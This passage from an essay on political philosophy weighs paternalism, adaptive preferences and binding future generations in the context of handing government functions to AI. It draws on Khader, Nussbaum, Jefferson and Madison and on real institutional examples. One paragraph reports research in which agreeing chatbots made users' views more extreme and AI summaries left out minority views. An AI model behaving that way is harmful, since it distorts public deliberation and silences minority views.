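The charge of paternalism is weaker when residents disagree. If 60% want the AI system and 40% want budget votes, either choice overrules some of them, and a minister who sided with the 40% might be protecting that group rather than trying to improve the other 60%. Many disputes about AI will also require overruling someone, because people share influence over institutions.

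### The objection from history

People with power have often claimed to know what others would want if they knew better. John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if the aim was to improve them. Lord Cromer, who ran Egypt for Britain from 1883 to 1907, condemned the veil as an obstacle to Egyptians' progress, but back in England he led a league that opposed votes for women.

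In *Feminism versus Multiculturalism*, the legal scholar Volpp criticizes the assumption that minority women are victims of their cultures. She traces it partly to colonialism and argues that it hides the choices these women make. The anthropologist Abu-Lughod says modern talk of equality and rights for Muslim women resembles colonial and missionary rhetoric. She objects that "saving" people implies superiority over them, and suggests working with them instead.

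Such diagnoses can also do practical harm. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader discusses programmes that try to raise the aspirations of girls who leave school early. A girl may have left because of violence in the classroom, or because marriage offers more security than any job she could get by staying. Forcing her back into a violent school could be disastrous, and so could stopping a marriage that is her only way out of poverty.

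Khader also criticises theories under which nobody can be autonomous in oppressive conditions. People usually defer to others' choices because they regard those choices as autonomous. If oppressed people lack autonomy by definition, others have even less reason to listen to people they already ignore. Some feminists of colour argue instead that oppression makes people especially alert to how society works and how to assert themselves in it.

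The same thing could happen with AI. The critic might be a professor whose letters the council has always answered, while the contented resident might be a cleaner who never won an argument with the benefits office until an AI assistant wrote her appeal. If the professor dismisses her approval as adaptation, he ignores the person who knows best how little influence she had before.

### When no answer counts against the theory

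The objection is at its most damaging if Ruth treats every answer as support for her view. If residents complain, they have lost something. If they are content, they must have adapted to losing it. This is inconsistent with the rules of probability, which require that

P(loss) = P(loss | content) × P(content) + P(loss | complaining) × P(complaining)

Ruth's estimate before she asks a resident has to be a weighted average of the estimates she would have after each possible answer. One answer can raise it only if the other lowers it.

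Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that residents have lost something important. She expects 90% of them to be content if they haven't, and 80% if they have, because most would adapt. If the first resident she meets is content, her estimate should fall to 47%. If that resident complains instead, it should rise to 67%. The possibility of adaptation makes contentment weak evidence that nothing was lost, but it doesn't make it evidence of a loss.

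Ruth could guard against this mistake by writing down beforehand what would count against a diagnosis of adaptation. Several findings would:

- Towns with working budget votes, and staff able to carry them out, choose the AI system and choose it again when the contract expires.
- Residents complain when the system performs badly and use whatever powers they still have, which people who had adapted to anything would be less likely to do.
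- Newcomers from towns with a strong tradition of self-government reach the same verdict as lifelong residents.
- Residents keep their view after learning how they came to hold it, and after several years under each arrangement.

None of these is decisive, since AI assistants might already have influenced people in towns that still had votes. But if all four were true and Ruth still diagnosed adaptation, she should tell the residents what could change her mind. She could drop the diagnosis and still believe that influence is valuable. She would then be disagreeing with them about values, and would have to give them reasons instead of attributing their opinions to adaptation.

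### Deliberating with the people concerned

Khader wants to keep the idea of adaptive preferences. In her 2011 book, she argues that public institutions should start with a vague, minimal idea of human flourishing and work out the details with the people they hope to help. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes three mistakes she warns outsiders against. People could make all three about AI.

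One mistake is "psychologizing the structural", or taking the best of several bad options for what someone really wants. A man may use an AI assistant for every official letter only because the council has closed its front desk. A second mistake is to overlook a forced trade-off. A nurse may give up her say in a clinic's rules for shorter shifts because nobody offers her both. A third is to confuse difference with deprivation. Some monks live well even though they hand many decisions to an abbot.

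The reviewer thinks Khader goes too far when she denies that adaptive preferences are failures of autonomy. On the reviewer's reading, she draws a conclusion about whether people's preferences are autonomous from the claim that it would be wrong to tell them to abandon their culture. Khader also concedes that her method has trouble with people who really don't want to flourish, though in *Adaptive Preferences* she recommends assuming that people generally do. If residents talked it through and still didn't want influence, Khader's method would give Ruth little support for overriding them, unless Ruth could show that their basic flourishing depended on having influence.

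The method works only if the conversation reveals what people think. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) supports using AI in public deliberation but describes some serious problems. In experiments, chatbots that agreed with people made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. People saw these chatbots as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed with them as biased, although both were equally biased. AI-written summaries also tend to under-represent minority views. If only a few residents missed budget votes, a summary might leave them out, even though they were the people Ruth most needed to hear from.

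Other results are more encouraging. In one experiment, an AI system asked people to explain the arguments for their own position and added no information. Their positions became less extreme, and they felt as much in control as people in the comparison groups. An organiser could use AI to translate or ask questions, but also publish everyone's original words and hold some meetings without AI. If the two kinds of meeting reached very different conclusions, that would be a warning sign.

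### Protecting opportunities and reasoning in public

Nussbaum answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that governments should secure opportunities and leave people free not to use them. She admits that this avoids the problem only "to some extent", because her idea of choice stresses critical reasoning in a way that doesn't fit many people's lives.

Her reply is more convincing for personal opportunities than for shared ones. A government can offer a woman schooling without making her attend. But a town can't both hold binding budget votes and give the AI system the final word, so residents who want the system to decide will sometimes lose to neighbours who call a vote. An assistant could also make the opportunity useless by never mentioning it. *Capabilities for All?* (Begon, 2017) proposes treating capabilities as forms of control instead of opportunities to do particular valuable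 things. That might suit delegation better, since people who hand over a task can still control whether and how an AI system does it.

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Amartya Sen argues that public reasoning about which capabilities matter should include people outside the community, because people who listen only to one another may never question their local assumptions. On this view, Ruth can legitimately argue with the residents as an outsider, and they can reject her arguments.

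But outsiders are useful only if they think independently. If Ruth and the residents drafted their arguments with the same AI model, they might share its blind spots, and so might every other town. Old records and communities that use little AI would then be especially valuable, because they could supply objections the model was unlikely to generate.

### Whether the present may bind the future

Ruth can at least argue with the people she judges. That isn't possible with people who haven't been born, yet laws passed today can bind them. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789, Jefferson denied that one generation has any right to bind another. He thought it self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use the earth but doesn't own it for ever.

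Jefferson argued that every law, constitution and public debt should lapse after 19 years, because most of the people who could have agreed to it would be dead by then. He used a French mortality table to calculate that half of all adults alive at any moment would die within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. By his reasoning, if the French under Louis XV had borrowed from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry", the next generation would owe the Genoese nothing.

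He also considered the objection that later generations are free anyway if they can repeal old laws. He answered that repealing a law is much harder than letting it expire, because factions, bribery and unfair representation get in the way.

Madison replied five months later, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the living inherit improvements as well as land, and owe something for them. He argued that some debts, such as those taken on to repel an invasion, also benefit people not yet born, and that a generation may even borrow mainly for their sake. He also argued that if every law expired, property rights would become uncertain and factions would fight over each renewal. He preferred to assume that people consent to existing laws unless they object.

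Both arguments apply to AI. Jefferson's principle would bar people today from either forbidding AI-run government forever or making it permanent. An irreversible transfer of influence binds later people more tightly than an ordinary law does, because they can't repeal it. Madison's principle is more favorable to the transfer, since AI systems that ended most disease might be worth more to later people than the influence they lost. But his idea of silent consent depends on people being able to change something by objecting. If they couldn't, their silence would be very weak evidence of consent.

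In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks how a constitution ratified two centuries ago can have so much power over people now. One answer compares adopting a constitution to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without swimming to his death. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejects this comparison, as Kis (2009) explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*. Ulysses was calm when he gave the order and expected to be irrational later, but a later majority can disagree with the founders without being irrational. If the danger is a passing panic, a compulsory delay would be enough. Ulysses's crew also had exact orders, whereas judges have to interpret vague principles.

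Waldron's objection counts heavily against a permanent ban on AI-run government. Supporters of the ban would be treating the contented people of 2100 as if their judgment were impaired, when those people might disagree with them. If people stayed content for decades, their contentment would also outlast any delay.

Holmes gives a better reason for binding later people. According to Kis, Holmes argued that a group can't decide anything together until it has settled how to decide, so rules that protect the procedure help later generations to act. A constitution could protect elections, courts and trained officials in the same way, without prescribing how people use them. It would still forbid later people from permanently giving up their power to decide. But anyone who gave it up would be deciding for everyone born afterwards, so the ban can be justified without assuming that anyone is irrational.

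### Measures that overrule more or fewer people

The case for any protective measure depends partly on how far it overrides what people want.

| Measure | Whose choices it limits |
|---|---|
| Keeping records | Nobody's, though someone has to pay |
| Preserving skills and exit routes | Almost nobody's, though it costs more |
| Advisory citizens' assemblies | Nobody's, since officials can reject the advice |
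| Representatives for future generations | Those of officials, who may have to justify their decisions |
| Expiry dates on authority given to AI | Those of people who want a permanent transfer and must win the argument again |
| Prohibition | Those of everyone who wants the transfer, even if they are a majority |
| Irreversible transfer to AI | Those of everyone later who wants influence back |

Records let later people choose whether to recover what was lost, without pushing them to do so. The Wampanoag used old documents to revive their language, but nobody had to learn it.

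A way back to an older system is useful only while people can still run that system. In 2006 Dutch campaigners showed that they could tamper with the country's voting machines, and by 2009 voters were marking paper ballots again. Counting paper ballots takes little training, but taking back a tax office or a power grid from AI would be much harder, so governments would have to keep paying people to practise running them without it.

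Citizens' assemblies bring together a small group, usually of 50 to 200 people according to Enríquez and colleagues, to study a question and make recommendations. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens considered abortion, and 64% of the members who voted favoured allowing it without restriction as to reasons. The following year, 66% of voters in a referendum chose to repeal the constitutional ban. Voters had the final say, so the assembly did not overrule anyone. An assembly on AI could work the same way, though it would have to limit how much its members relied on AI to prepare.

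Representatives for future generations have had mixed results. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016 who advises public bodies and reviews their decisions. The commissioner opposed a planned motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, citing cost among its reasons. Israel created a similar post in 2001 but didn't fill it again after the first commissioner's term ended in 2006. Hungary merged its independent office into that of a general ombudsman in 2012. Current politicians can get rid of such a representative quite easily. The representative also has to guess what later people will want, but could defend their opportunities if Sugden is right that people benefit from opportunities whatever they turn out to want.

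Expiry dates make people decide again, but they may decide quickly. When 16 surveillance powers in the US Patriot Act of 2001 came up for renewal, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the others, which the government had used to collect phone records in bulk, lapsed in June 2015. Congress restored it the next day in a narrower form, and it expired again in 2020. New York comes closer to Jefferson's plan by asking voters every 20 years whether to hold a convention to revise the state constitution. In 2017 about 83% voted no. Their vote is better evidence of consent than silence would be, because a yes would have led to a convention. But if an AI contract expired and nobody else could do the work, a parliament would have little choice but to renew it.

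Prohibition overrides the most people, but it need not be paternalistic or permanent. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the voting machines that about two million people had used in the 2005 federal election, holding that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge. Germany went back to paper ballots, although the court had found no sign of errors and let the 2005 result stand. To protect every voter's ability to check the count, the court overrode officials who preferred machines. It was not trying to save those officials from their own bad judgment. Legislators remained free to introduce machines whose results voters could check for themselves.
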